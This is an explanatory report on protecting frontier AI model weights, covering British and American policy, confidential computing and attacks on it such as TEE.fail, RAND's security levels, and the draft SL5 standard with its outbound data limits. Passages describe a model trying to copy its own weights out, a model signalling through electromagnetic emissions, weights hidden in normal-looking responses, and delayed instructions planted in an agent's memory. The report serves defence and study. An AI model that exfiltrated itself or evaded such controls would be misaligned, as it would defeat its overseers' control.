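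The NSA's record includes some bad choices. It kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for its own use until someone stole its tool for exploiting the flaw and published the tool in 2017. The WannaCry attack, which the United States blamed on North Korea, used that tool to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. In 2013, journalists drawing on documents leaked by Edward Snowden accused the NSA of promoting a standard for random number generation with a weakness that the agency could exploit. NIST withdrew the standard the following year.

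In the 1970s, the NSA helped to design the Data Encryption Standard. It strengthened the cipher against a method of attack that academics had not yet discovered, but it also favoured a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every possible key.

The discoveries at OpenAI and Anthropic raise the same suspicion, since an agency that reads foreign communications would benefit from being one of the few to know about a weakness. However, the NSA urged everyone to adopt encryption that removes the weakness, which suggests that it did not care only about exploiting it. According to VandeHei, the agency issued its public warning in December sooner than the companies had expected, and all three welcomed the instructions that followed. A pause could still give the NSA a private advantage until organisations switch.

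Separating the two jobs completely would have a drawback, because the people who attack foreign networks are the ones who know how foreign attackers are likely to work. Britain keeps its cybersecurity centre inside GCHQ for a similar reason, but a separate body, AISI, tests the models. The American order moves a little towards such a separation. It has the Treasury, CISA and the NSA form a clearinghouse to check software flaws and distribute repairs, which gives officials outside the NSA a say.

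The clearinghouse may not learn of every flaw the NSA finds. The government's published procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw, which dates from 2017, makes exceptions where an agreement with a private partner restricts disclosure. Executive Order 14409 calls for nondisclosure terms when developers share their models. Depending on how officials write those terms, a flaw that the NSA finds using a company's unreleased model could fall within the exception.

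## Britain's research programme on secure AI infrastructure

The British government has begun with research on the computers themselves, whereas the NSA helps American AI companies mainly with warnings, tests and advice. On 29 January 2026, DSIT, then the science and technology department, joined AISI and the NCSC in publishing a call for information about a programme to protect model weights and other sensitive assets. They asked AI developers, chipmakers, data centre operators and universities which attacks worried them most, how they dealt with those attacks and what might work better.

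The call does not divide the work among the three bodies, but their usual roles suggest how they might share it. DSIT made policy on computing and ran the consultation. The AI Security Institute studies advanced models, works with their developers, and develops and tests ways to reduce the risks. The NCSC, as part of GCHQ, knows how capable states break into networks. It also has long experience with cross-domain solutions, which the call lists among Britain's strengths.

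Respondents to the call had until 28 February to send up to five unclassified pages, which the UK government planned to use to choose research priorities and design early technical pilots. The call was neither a procurement nor a funding competition, and the programme does not make rules. The programme also has a commercial aim, to make Britain "a trusted location for frontier AI development and deployment", and the government asked respondents who would buy better security and how much investment the threat justified.

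### Eight research areas in one cluster

The call lists eight research areas, which are easier to understand as parts of one system. Suppose a developer sends its model's two-terabyte weights to a British cluster, a group of servers whose AI chips work together over fast links. A government analyst then sends the model a question.

The first research area is cross-domain solutions, which are needed to bring the weights into the cluster without giving an intruder a way to introduce malicious software or take the weights out. Existing products take a document apart and rebuild it, but this would not help with weights, because no rule distinguishes a harmful number from a harmless one. A device can check little more than the file's format and the developer's signature. The programme aims to adapt products designed for defence networks to the much larger volumes of an AI cluster, and to make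 them ordinary commercial products. The NCSC's new cross-domain guidance has a similar aim. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the guidance should make the technology simpler to adopt outside defence and intelligence.

Next, the servers have to be trustworthy. An attacker who alters firmware, the low-level software that runs before the operating system, can remain on a machine even after its owner reinstalls everything else. Secure boot prevents this by making each program check the next one's digital signature before starting it. Ordinary servers have had secure boot for years, but AI servers are harder to cover completely because their graphics processors, network cards and management controllers come from different makers and each have their own firmware. Attestation then gives someone elsewhere evidence of what the server has loaded.

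The developer also wants the weights to run only on approved machines. The call refers to this as "digital rights management", a term borrowed from the technology that stops people copying films. The weights stay encrypted until an approved machine receives the key, so an administrator who copies the file to a portable drive cannot use the copy. The machine can also block weights whose fingerprint differs from the approved one, which guards against tampering.

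A stronger version would put the weights inside tamper-resistant hardware built only to protect them. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society to rank security measures. The specialists ranked this kind of "secure weight module" eighth in importance and confidential computing, which is the programme's fourth area, fourth. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing, but neither measure is among the recommendations that the paper links to Irregular's business.

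The analyst's question arrives encrypted. Quantum-resistant encryption, which is ready for use, can protect it from a spy who records it now to decrypt later. The fifth area also includes cryptography that would let the cluster calculate an answer without decrypting the question. This would protect the analyst even if an attacker controlled the chips, but today it typically makes the calculation thousands of times slower, which rules it out for large models.

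A model of this size does not fit on one chip, so it is split across many chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. An intruder who controls one server might use these links to reach the others. Nvidia's H100 chips can send each other about 450 gigabytes a second, fast enough to transfer all the weights in less than five seconds. Conventional monitoring devices cannot inspect traffic at that speed, and slowing the links would slow the model. Researchers could build checks into the switches and network cards, or look only for suspicious patterns, such as a server contacting a storage system it does not need.

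The seventh area is telemetry, the measurements and logs from every part of the system. It helps defenders notice an intrusion and work out afterwards what the intruder reached. They need to notice quickly, since the fastest AI model in AISI's Zero Energy test took control of the hardest simulated network in little more than five hours. But more detailed logs create another place for secrets to leak, and confidential computing hides from the operator some of the activity a security team would want to watch.

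Finally, the answer goes back to the analyst. A rival who asks enough questions may learn about the model without entering the data centre, either by training another model on the answers or by calculating some of the weights from them. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities recovered one layer from each of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 in query fees. OpenAI then changed its service to make this harder. One layer is a tiny part of a model, so training on answers is the greater commercial threat. Developers can limit how many questions each customer asks and look for suspicious patterns, though a patient attacker can spread the questions over many accounts.

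The call asked respondents how mature each method was and how much it reduced speed, but gave no estimates. The following judgements are based on published measurements where these exist, and otherwise on how engineers use the methods today.

| Research area | Maturity | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-domain solutions | Established for documents, experimental for AI clusters | Small for text, potentially large for bulk data |
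| Secure boot and attestation | Common on servers, incomplete across clusters | Mostly a delay at start-up |
| Controls on copying weights | Key release is on sale; weight modules are proposals | Mostly a delay when loading the model |
| Confidential computing | On sale for leading AI chips | A few per cent for typical requests |
| Advanced cryptography | Quantum-resistant encryption is ready; computing on encrypted data is mostly research | Negligible for the first, prohibitive for the second |
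| Monitoring of chip links | Early research | Unknown; inspecting all traffic could cost a great deal |
| Telemetry | Common on servers, less complete for AI chips | Usually small, but logs need storage |
| Defence against extraction | Partial measures in use | Small, though limits can obstruct heavy users |

Some of these methods interfere with each other. If nobody at the data centre can read the analyst's question, nobody there can check whether it is part of an attempt to copy the model. The check would have to run inside the protected hardware, and the analyst would have to trust that it does not record her question.

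### How a server proves what it is running

Confidential computing on an AI server has to keep the operator out of the chips and give a distant developer reason to believe that it has done so. The details vary by manufacturer. With Nvidia's H100, the process works roughly like this:

1. The makers of the main processor and the graphics processor give every chip a secret signing key. They also issue certificates that let anyone check a signature made with it.
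2. When the server starts, each chip checks its firmware and computes a fingerprint of it, a short number that changes if anyone alters the firmware.
3. The main processor creates a protected virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer within the server. It encrypts that machine's memory with a key that stays inside the processor, so the operator's own software sees only scrambled data.
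4. The protected machine asks the graphics processor for a signed report, checks it and sets up an encrypted channel between them. The graphics processor blocks other access to its memory.
5. The developer's key server sends the protected machine a random number. The reply is a signed report with that number, the fingerprints and a new public key, whose private half exists only inside the protected machine. The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old report.
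6. The key server checks the signatures, confirms that the makers have not withdrawn the certificates, and compares the fingerprints with the developer's approved list.
7. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the key to the weights so that only the protected machine can open it. That machine decrypts the weights and sends them through the encrypted channel to the graphics processor.

If any fingerprint is wrong, the key server sends nothing and the weights stay encrypted. The analyst's software can run the same checks before sending her question, so she does not have to rely on the data centre's promise of confidentiality.

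Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data as it moves between the two processors. In 2024, researchers at Phala Network, a company that sells confidential computing, found that the H100's protected mode slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7 per cent. The largest models they tried slowed down very little, because they do more calculation for each piece of data that moves. Those models were far smaller than one with a trillion parameters spread over many chips. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, can also encrypt the links between graphics processors, and Nvidia says this barely reduces speed.

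### How the protection fails

Attestation identifies the software on a server but cannot show that the software is free of flaws. If the approved version contains a bug that lets an intruder read the weights, it will still produce the fingerprint the developer expects. The approved list is a target too, because an employee who can add an entry can make the key server accept a malicious program.

Side channels are a subtler problem. Programs that share a processor affect each other's speed, so one program can sometimes infer another's secrets by timing its own work. In 2018, researchers used an attack of this kind called Foreshadow to extract the signing keys that Intel processors used for attestation. Intel issued fixes and could withdraw the affected keys, but other researchers have since found more leaks in Intel and AMD processors. Encrypted traffic can also leak information. Microsoft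 researchers showed in 2025 that someone watching encrypted traffic between a user and a chatbot could often identify the topic of conversation from the size and timing of the messages. Padding the messages or sending them in batches reduces this leak, but uses more bandwidth or slows the responses.

Attackers with physical access to the machine have a further advantage. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They put a device that cost less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. These processors always encrypt the same data at the same location in the same way, so an observer can see when a value repeats. The researchers used these patterns to recover attestation keys from Intel processors. On AMD processors, they recovered signing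 keys from software running inside a protected virtual machine.

Someone with a stolen attestation key can make an unprotected machine look protected, and the developer's key server would then send that machine the key to the weights. The researchers showed that their attack also undermined Nvidia's protection, because the graphics processor depends on a genuine protected machine on the main processor. Intel and AMD replied that confidential computing was not designed to stop such physical attacks.

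Better memory encryption would hide the repeated values, but the processor would have to store and check extra data for every block of memory. Intel's first version of the technology did this and could protect only about 128 megabytes at a time. The two-terabyte model is more than 15,000 times larger. Manufacturers gave up some protection so that the technology would work with large programs, and AI models are among the largest.

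Confidential computing is therefore most useful against hackers and remote administrators, who cannot attach a device to the memory. It gives a developer much less protection from an operator who can spend days alone with the server. The developer must also trust the chipmakers, because anyone who controls a maker's master signing key could issue certificates for fake chips. Britain, like France and Australia, relies mostly on American chipmakers.

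### Published responses

Few respondents have published their submissions. The fullest published one comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry group within the Linux Foundation whose members include chipmakers and cloud companies that sell confidential computing technology. The group recommends the technology for most of the problems in the call, but acknowledges that protected hardware does not stop someone from extracting a model through its answers and cannot detect poisoned data entering a model.

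The consortium's central argument is about the "trust gap" between a model's owner and the company that runs the servers. Contracts and security certificates are promises about how the operator will behave, whereas attestation gives the owner evidence to check. The argument is sound against a dishonest administrator without physical access to the servers, but the consortium also wants developers to assume that the infrastructure itself is untrusted. After TEE.fail, a developer who took that literally would have to rely partly on the building's physical security, including its guards, or keep the most valuable weights out of other companies' data centres.

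The consortium's most practical suggestion for research is a common format for attestation reports. AMD, Intel, Arm and Nvidia each have their own, so a developer whose cluster mixes their chips has to check several kinds of evidence and decide whether together they cover the whole machine. The consortium also wants operators to isolate AI agents from the host system and give each one an identity tied to its code. It warns that an attacker can plant an instruction in an agent's long-term memory that takes effect only later, and that the delay makes the attack very hard to detect with conventional monitoring.

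The consortium expects organisations with valuable models or sensitive data, such as defence bodies and hospitals, to pay for the technology, and it expects regulation to increase demand. Gekker and colleagues are less confident that the market will provide enough security. Their specialists ranked public-private partnerships sixth in importance. One purpose of these partnerships would be to fund security that an individual company could not justify commercially. A developer whose weights are stolen loses money, but the thief may also use the model to harm other people, so a company that considers only its own losses would spend too little on security.

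HackerOne welcomed the three bodies' joint leadership in its *Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information* (2026). The company runs programmes that pay outside researchers to report security flaws. This testing could complement attestation by looking for bugs in the approved software.

### From the call to late 2026

The government said in January that it might publish a short summary of the responses without naming anyone. It does not appear to have done so by December, nor to have announced a pilot or a budget for the programme. Since GCHQ is involved, some of the work may be under way in secret, but companies deciding whether to build products for this market have had little public information to guide them.

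DSIT's abolition in July complicated matters, because the department had run the consultation. The UK government's fact sheet on the reorganisation does not mention the programme. The Cabinet Office is most likely to take it over, since it now has both AISI and responsibility for AI strategy, while the NCSC remains part of GCHQ. The extra £120 million that the Treasury announced for AISI in October could pay for such research, but the government has not publicly set any of the money aside for it.

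The nearest thing to new money is the £18 million for hardware security research in the *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), which DSIT published in June, a few weeks before the department was abolished. That is less than 2 per cent of the plan's £1.1 billion. The plan favours CHERI, a British technology that makes the processor limit which parts of memory a program can use. Many attacks work by tricking a program into reading or writing memory it should not touch, and CHERI blocks whole classes of them. It would make the approved software harder to exploit, which attestation alone cannot do. However, the leading AI chips do not use CHERI, so it is more likely to appear first in the processors and controllers around them.

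The same plan sets aside £400 million for specialised chips in the AI Research Resource's next supercomputer. It describes public purchasing as a chance to set expectations for security as well as performance. The government could therefore require attestation in chips it buys, without passing a law. Buying from several young companies will worsen the consortium's problem of incompatible reports unless officials insist on a common format.

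By October, ministers were talking more about attacks by AI than about the theft of AI. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that two pilots would be extended, after frontier models used in them had helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. These pilots use AI to defend ordinary computers and are separate from those envisaged in the January call. The Cabinet Office also promised work on incidents caused by AI agents and support for "AI verification", which means checking claims about how a company has developed and tested a system. Attestation could provide some of the evidence, for instance by showing that the model in use is the one AISI tested.

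The AI minister now attends cabinet. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said AISI would help shape international thinking on technical standards during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He also told AI companies not to release systems they could not adequately control, and said the government would legislate "wherever necessary". He has not proposed a legal duty to protect model weights.

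### Advice for data centres and AI Growth Zones

TEE.fail requires someone to reach the server, so the building is part of the defence. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) and the NCSC jointly advise data centre owners on this. NPSA's *Data Centre Security*, a summary for senior managers that dates from 2022, tells them to start from their own assessment of the risks because no single design suits every site. Its main recommendations are:

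- physically separate communications routes, more than one source of power, and protection for the rooms that contain building services;
- strict control of access to the data hall, especially where several customers share it;
- tight limits on entry to "meet-me rooms", where telecoms companies connect their cables to the building, with searches of people entering and leaving;
- checks on staff and suppliers as well as on visitors;
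- an assumption that attackers will eventually get into the computers, so that owners plan to detect them and limit the damage.

Exit searches are particularly relevant to model weights, which fit on a portable drive. The advice also warns owners that some foreign governments, such as those of China and Russia, may demand access to data. It does not mention the United States, whose CLOUD Act lets courts order American companies to produce data they control abroad.

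Fuller guidance covers accidents as well as spying. NPSA's *Data centre security* describes the March 2021 fire that destroyed one of the French company OVHcloud's data centres and damaged another. For new sites, NPSA's *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks* recommends planning security from the design stage, because early mistakes can weaken the finished building. It also recommends showing sensitive plans only to people who need them. NPSA provides its detailed advice on covert break-ins only through a restricted website and its own advisers.

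The two agencies offer the summary for information only, do not guarantee that it is accurate or complete, and accept no liability for loss. An owner can ignore it without breaking the law, although customers may require similar measures in their contracts.

AI Growth Zones are designated areas where the government helps very large data centres obtain planning permission and electricity. The UK government's *AI Growth Zones* (2025) requires applicants to show access to at least 500 megawatts of power by 2030 and at least 100 acres of land by 2028. They must also provide evidence on water, planning and local support. None of the criteria covers protection against spies, thieves or hackers, so a site could win designation without following the agencies' advice.

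The later package of incentives did not add a security condition. The UK government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) calls data centres on British soil "essential for protecting sensitive data", but its measures deal with grid connections, electricity prices, planning and local jobs. It estimates that these measures could save a 500-megawatt data centre up to £80 million a year on electricity. The government could make part of that discount depend on an independent security inspection. This would be quicker than a new law but might drive away some of the investors the zones are meant to attract.

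Binding rules may come through planning or cybersecurity law. Since January 2026, developers of very large data centres have been able to ask a minister for consent instead of the local council. A promised national policy statement could set security expectations for these projects, but Osborne Clarke's *Data Centres* (2026) reported in June that the government had not yet begun consulting on it.

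The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is further along, would bring data centres under Britain's existing security regulations for essential services. *If you build it will they come*, by the law firm BCLP, explains that operators would have to notify their regulator and the NCSC of a serious cyber incident within 24 hours and send a full report within 72 hours. The bill had not become law by October. That month, the Cabinet Office said it would explore strengthening the bill against AI risks, including systems that escape human control, and look at how companies should report near misses.

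Even then, the law might leave model weights exposed. In many data centres, the operator provides the building, power and cooling, while the customer owns and runs the servers. A duty on the operator would cover the fence and the meet-me room, where networks connect, but might not apply to an AI developer whose own administrators could copy the weights. Ministers could place a duty on developers too, but would first need to decide how strong an attacker developers must be able to resist.

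## Security levels for model weights and the draft standard for the highest

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to the attackers it should stop. Ministers can use this scale as a starting point when deciding which attackers AI developers must be able to resist. RAND's researchers judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, the highest level. A group of security engineers has since drafted a standard for SL5, with help from people at Anthropic and OpenAI.

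### How RAND built the scale

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six information security specialists from national security agencies. From these interviews and published accounts of real attacks, the team listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code, usually through a software flaw;
- stealing or guessing passwords and other credentials;
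- breaking the access-control system, for instance through a back door in its encryption;
- going round the defences, for instance to a less secure copy of the weights;
- attacking the AI software, or copying the model through its answers;
- eavesdropping on cables and electronic emissions, or reaching an air-gapped network;
- entering the building, by methods that range from a planted device to a military takeover;
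- tampering with suppliers' products;
- bribing, blackmailing or planting employees.

Attackers have already used most of these methods against real targets. For a few advanced state methods without public evidence, the team relied on testimony from several experts.

The experts then estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, on a scale of 1 to 5, assuming the victim was an average technology company with ordinary defences. The team placed each countermeasure at the lowest security level where the matching attacker scored above 1 for the method that the countermeasure blocks. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for the strongest attackers, so a company that plans only for criminals may have overlooked them.

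| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Weights reachable only through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
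| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for Top Secret compartments, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND defines SL5, the highest level, more cautiously than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers its level covers, whereas one could "plausibly" claim that an SL5 system stops most of them.

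The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about stronger attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scale is therefore least certain for the attackers that most concern governments. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most.

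RAND offers the levels as a guide and does not certify that anyone meets them. A company's strong defences in one area, such as excellent encryption, do not make up for a weakness in another, such as an administrator who takes bribes, because a thief needs only one way in.

The scale also covers only the weights. A company's training methods are valuable too, and an engineer can explain some of them in a short conversation. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* covers the machines that run finished models, while RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* covers this know-how, describing 44 attack methods and setting out five parallel levels. A rival that learned the training methods would still have to pay for its own training run, so protecting the weights is still worthwhile even if some ideas leak.

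### What companies claim and who has checked

Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024) that no company met SL3. Lisa Thiergart, who leads the work on the SL5 standard, was more favourable in her May 2025 talk *Security*. She thought most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that the most advanced might have begun on SL4. She works with their security staff, so she is better informed than most outsiders, but she acknowledged that the companies had not stated this publicly.

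Anthropic has its own scale of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's description of the attackers that the ASL-3 security standard covers, which include criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard is close to RAND's SL3. It does not cover states that design a new attack for one target, which SL4 is meant to stop.

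Anthropic (2026) rewrote its safety policy in February. Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the ASL-3 protections still apply and that the company now recommends SL4 for the industry. But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic made some protections, including a RAND security level, conditional on other companies matching them. Anthropic therefore wants the industry to reach SL4, but does not appear to claim that it has done so itself.

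OpenAI describes its security measures but does not state a security level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September, rated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model with a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and the encryption of checkpoints among the new safeguards. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, so encrypting it protects against theft from storage. Other developers disclose less, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some have made no public security commitments.

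Outside checks on these claims are weak. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a section on how those reviewers are selected and what they can access. Reviewing a risk report is useful, but it does not test security the way an attempt to steal the weights would. OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities, but those tests would not show how well the company protects the model.

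No independent body appears to have published a finding that any developer meets a particular RAND level. There is no agreed way to make such a finding, since Gekker and colleagues list protocols for auditing AI companies among what the field still has to develop. Their specialists ranked this work seventh in importance. The gap is real, although Irregular, which employs three of the authors, sells such audits and would benefit.

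The leading American companies are probably at about SL3, with some measures from SL4. That may protect them less than it would have in 2024, because each level is tied to what its attackers can do. When RAND's experts made their estimates, no AI model could take over a hardened company network. In the AI Security Institute's 2026 test, with no defenders responding, GPT-6 Astra did so at a median cost of $429. A criminal group with a similar model might now carry out attacks that the experts expected only from states.

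### A standard that asks companies to start early

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) released version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded a year earlier. The group's page at the Institute for Security and Technology, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, lists AI companies, data centre operators, chip suppliers and national security leaders among the participants. The draft's acknowledgements list Anthropic's deputy security chief, OpenAI's security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, with the caveat that being listed does not mean endorsement.

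The attacker in the draft is equivalent to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. They spend years on one operation, with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. RAND's 2024 report and the draft both treat this as a rare, top-priority effort. Even a very capable intelligence service could not afford many operations this large.

The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. A company would therefore put up the shielded buildings and order suitable chips now, but adopt the most inconvenient working rules only when it needed them. Version 0.1 covers only preparations that take years, such as building shielded halls and redesigning chips.

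The draft standard is intended mainly for companies whose models are close to doing AI research on their own. Such a model could be worth more inside the company than on sale to customers, so the company could give up those sales and cut the model off from the internet. The draft cites a January 2026 essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor by itself. If he is right, the models that most need SL5 will arrive before the buildings are ready.

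Each company decides which of its models need this protection. The draft calls them "covered models", a label unrelated to the "covered frontier models" that the NSA's director identifies under the 2026 executive order. The standard also protects research, software, and the data that go into and come out of the models. It aims to prevent sabotage and disruption as well as theft. The draft treats a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but leaves specific measures against this threat for a later version.

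The draft consists of additions to a catalogue of security controls that NIST publishes as Special Publication 800-53. Many of the controls contain blanks for an organisation to fill in. One control requires a diverse set of technologies for certain components, but leaves blank which ones. Thiergart and colleagues fill in the encryption devices between buildings and require at least two suppliers. They supplement 43 controls in this way.

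Companies that already use NIST's catalogue can see exactly what SL5 would add. A company that implemented all 43 additions would still not be at SL5, because the draft leaves out most ordinary security measures. The full standard is meant to build on Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's grade for Secret cloud services. NIST is separately drafting its own guidance for AI data centres.

### An isolated network with a smaller one inside

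Under the draft, a company would run its most sensitive work on an "SL5 Network" with no connection to outside networks. Weight enclaves within this network would hold the systems that need direct access to the weights for training, inference and research into how a model works internally.

Suppose a model designs an experiment to make its successor cheaper to train. The model runs inside the enclave, but the experiment does not have to:

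1. The model writes the code for the experiment, and the code leaves the enclave through a connection with a hard limit on outbound data.
2. A confined machine elsewhere on the SL5 Network runs the code with few privileges. Nobody has to review every line first, so research can move quickly.
3. The results return to the model, which plans the next experiment.
4. If a later experiment needs the weights themselves, its code has to enter the enclave. Staff must test it and add a digital signature, and the chips refuse to run anything unsigned.

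Researchers could not run live coding sessions inside the enclave, in which they type a command, look at the result and try another. Many work this way today, so those who study a model's weights would probably lose the most time.

A company with offices and data centres in several cities could connect the wider SL5 Network between them, as long as the traffic at each connection passed through two encryption devices in a row. The devices would come from different manufacturers, so an attacker who knew a flaw in one would still have to get past the other. Each enclave, however, must be in a single building, with no direct network connection to another enclave. For any transfer above the outbound limit, staff would have to carry the data on encrypted disks.

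The building requirements follow the American rules for SCIFs. Computers with access to protected information would be in "Red Zones", fully enclosed by walls, floor and ceiling, where windows are normally forbidden and nobody may bring in a wireless device. People would enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, which stops one person from following another in. Enclave computers would also need shielded cabinets that cut radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. The shielding is meant to guard against listening devices and against a model that might learn to send messages by varying its own computer's emissions.

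The draft sorts jobs into five "sensitivity levels", SenL-1 to SenL-5, which are separate from RAND's SL1 to SL5. SenL-1 is for ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for custodians of the weights. Everyone would fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances. The company would interview candidates for the top two levels, as well as people who know them. Staff at SenL-3 and above would report foreign contacts, and those at SenL-4 and above would also give notice of travel.

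Two people would have to approve sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one would need SenL-5. Two authorised people would also have to be present in a Red Zone at all times. This would make it harder for a single administrator to copy files unnoticed, as Edward Snowden did.

The physical rules could make daily work difficult. All access points to the SL5 Network must be in Red Zones, which only people with SenL-5 may enter unescorted. Taken literally, this means a researcher who runs experiments and never touches the weights would need either SenL-5, the custodians' level, or a constant escort. A company would then have to give its highest clearance to hundreds of people or employ a great many escorts.

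### What today's chips lack

The standard assumes that an attacker may control the server around an AI chip, so the chip should protect the weights by itself. It would prove its identity through attestation, decrypt data only internally, and encrypt anything it sent to another chip. It would also detect physical tampering and perhaps erase its secrets in response.

Current products meet part of the draft standard. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can encrypt the links between them, but they depend on the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. Under the draft, the AI chip would control both. Vendors also exclude physical attacks, such as TEE.fail, from the protection they promise.

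Signed code leaves another gap, because an attacker who controls the server could leak the weights by calling approved operations, each harmless in its normal place, in an unapproved order. For example, one operation might copy part of the weights to another area of memory, and a second might then return that area's contents as output.

Thiergart and colleagues see two possible solutions. Firmware on the chip could accept only an approved sequence of operations, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. Or engineers could combine many small operations into one larger program and verify that it cannot leak data, either alone or together with other programs. Companies could use the second method without waiting for chipmakers, but it would make the software more complicated. They do not yet know whether either method would work for all of an enclave's tasks.

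Chipmakers need years to add security features because they have to settle them before a design goes to the factory. The design of a chip that a data centre receives in 2028 may already be well advanced. Nvidia's commercial customers mostly want speed, so a few AI companies would have to persuade it to give up some speed or chip area for protection against attacks by states. The draft lists whether suitable chips will be available in time as an open question.

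### The outbound limit in numbers

The limit on data leaving an enclave is meant to work even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the thief. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used.

Take a model with one trillion parameters and store each in one byte, half the space assumed in the earlier two-terabyte example. The weights then fill 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits:

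8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000,000 bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days.

Text needs far less capacity. An answer of 375 words is about 2,000 characters, or 16,000 bits uncompressed. The figures in the second column below assume that ordinary answers fill the connection, and those in the third assume that a thief uses all of it.

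| Outbound limit | Answers per second | Time to remove 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 62,500 | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 6,250 | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 62 | 93 days |
| 85 kilobits per second | 5 | 3 years |

At 1 megabit per second, a company's staff could receive more than five million answers a day. A thief who used the whole connection could copy the weights in 93 days, but this would block those answers and somebody would notice. A thief who used a tenth of it would need about two and a half years, by which time the company would probably have replaced the model. Still, 93 days is not a comfortable margin against an attacker prepared to spend years, and a thief with access to two enclaves that held the same model could halve the time by taking half the weights from each.

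AI agents would use up the allowance much faster than people would. If 10,000 copies of a model each wrote 50 tokens a second, with about four characters to a token, they would produce 16 megabits per second. Output at that rate could carry the weights out in less than six days. The limit would therefore hamper automated research, which is the main purpose of the standard.

The draft suggests sending out less data. The company could remove the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer, or send only a plan and have a weaker model outside carry it out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* goes further, with a design in which a weaker model asks the strongest model tightly limited questions and then writes the full text. Compression also helps defenders, because text usually shrinks more than weights do. But *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that thieves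 can compress weights too, so a company needs a wide margin.

An attacker might hide model weights inside responses that look normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the model would have produced the outgoing responses. This would reduce the amount of data an attacker could hide in them and could lengthen a covert theft from hours to years. According to the paper, Anthropic already limits outbound traffic.

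Training one model across several sites is much harder to reconcile with the limit. In the usual method, each site calculates an adjustment for every parameter and shares it with the others before the next step. At one byte each, the adjustments total another terabyte. If a step took ten seconds, each site would need to send 800 gigabits per second. Sharing once a day would reduce this to about 93 megabits per second, but a connection that fast could also carry out the full weights in a day.

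Researchers can compress the adjustments or share them less often, though doing too much of either may harm the model. The draft's fallback is to carry them on encrypted disks. For one kind of training, the draft mentions daily exchanges by disk, but calls the idea speculative. A company that followed the standard would probably train each covered model at one very large site, and would need enough electricity there.

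Version 0.1 gives no number for the outbound limit. Each company is to set its own, based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects, and the draft lists the threshold as an open question. RAND's experts had disagreed about such limits in 2024, with some calling them extremely useful and others calling them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Based on the arithmetic, the first group seems right about a model that answers people's questions in text. The second group has a better case when the limit applies to thousands of agents or to training across sites.

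### Vetting, hostile data and long cables

According to the draft standard, a private company probably cannot vet its staff well enough. It can check criminal records and interview referees but has no access to intelligence files. Privacy laws in Illinois and in California, where many AI companies are based, may also restrict how closely it monitors employees. The draft has no settled method for screening foreign citizens or staff in overseas offices.

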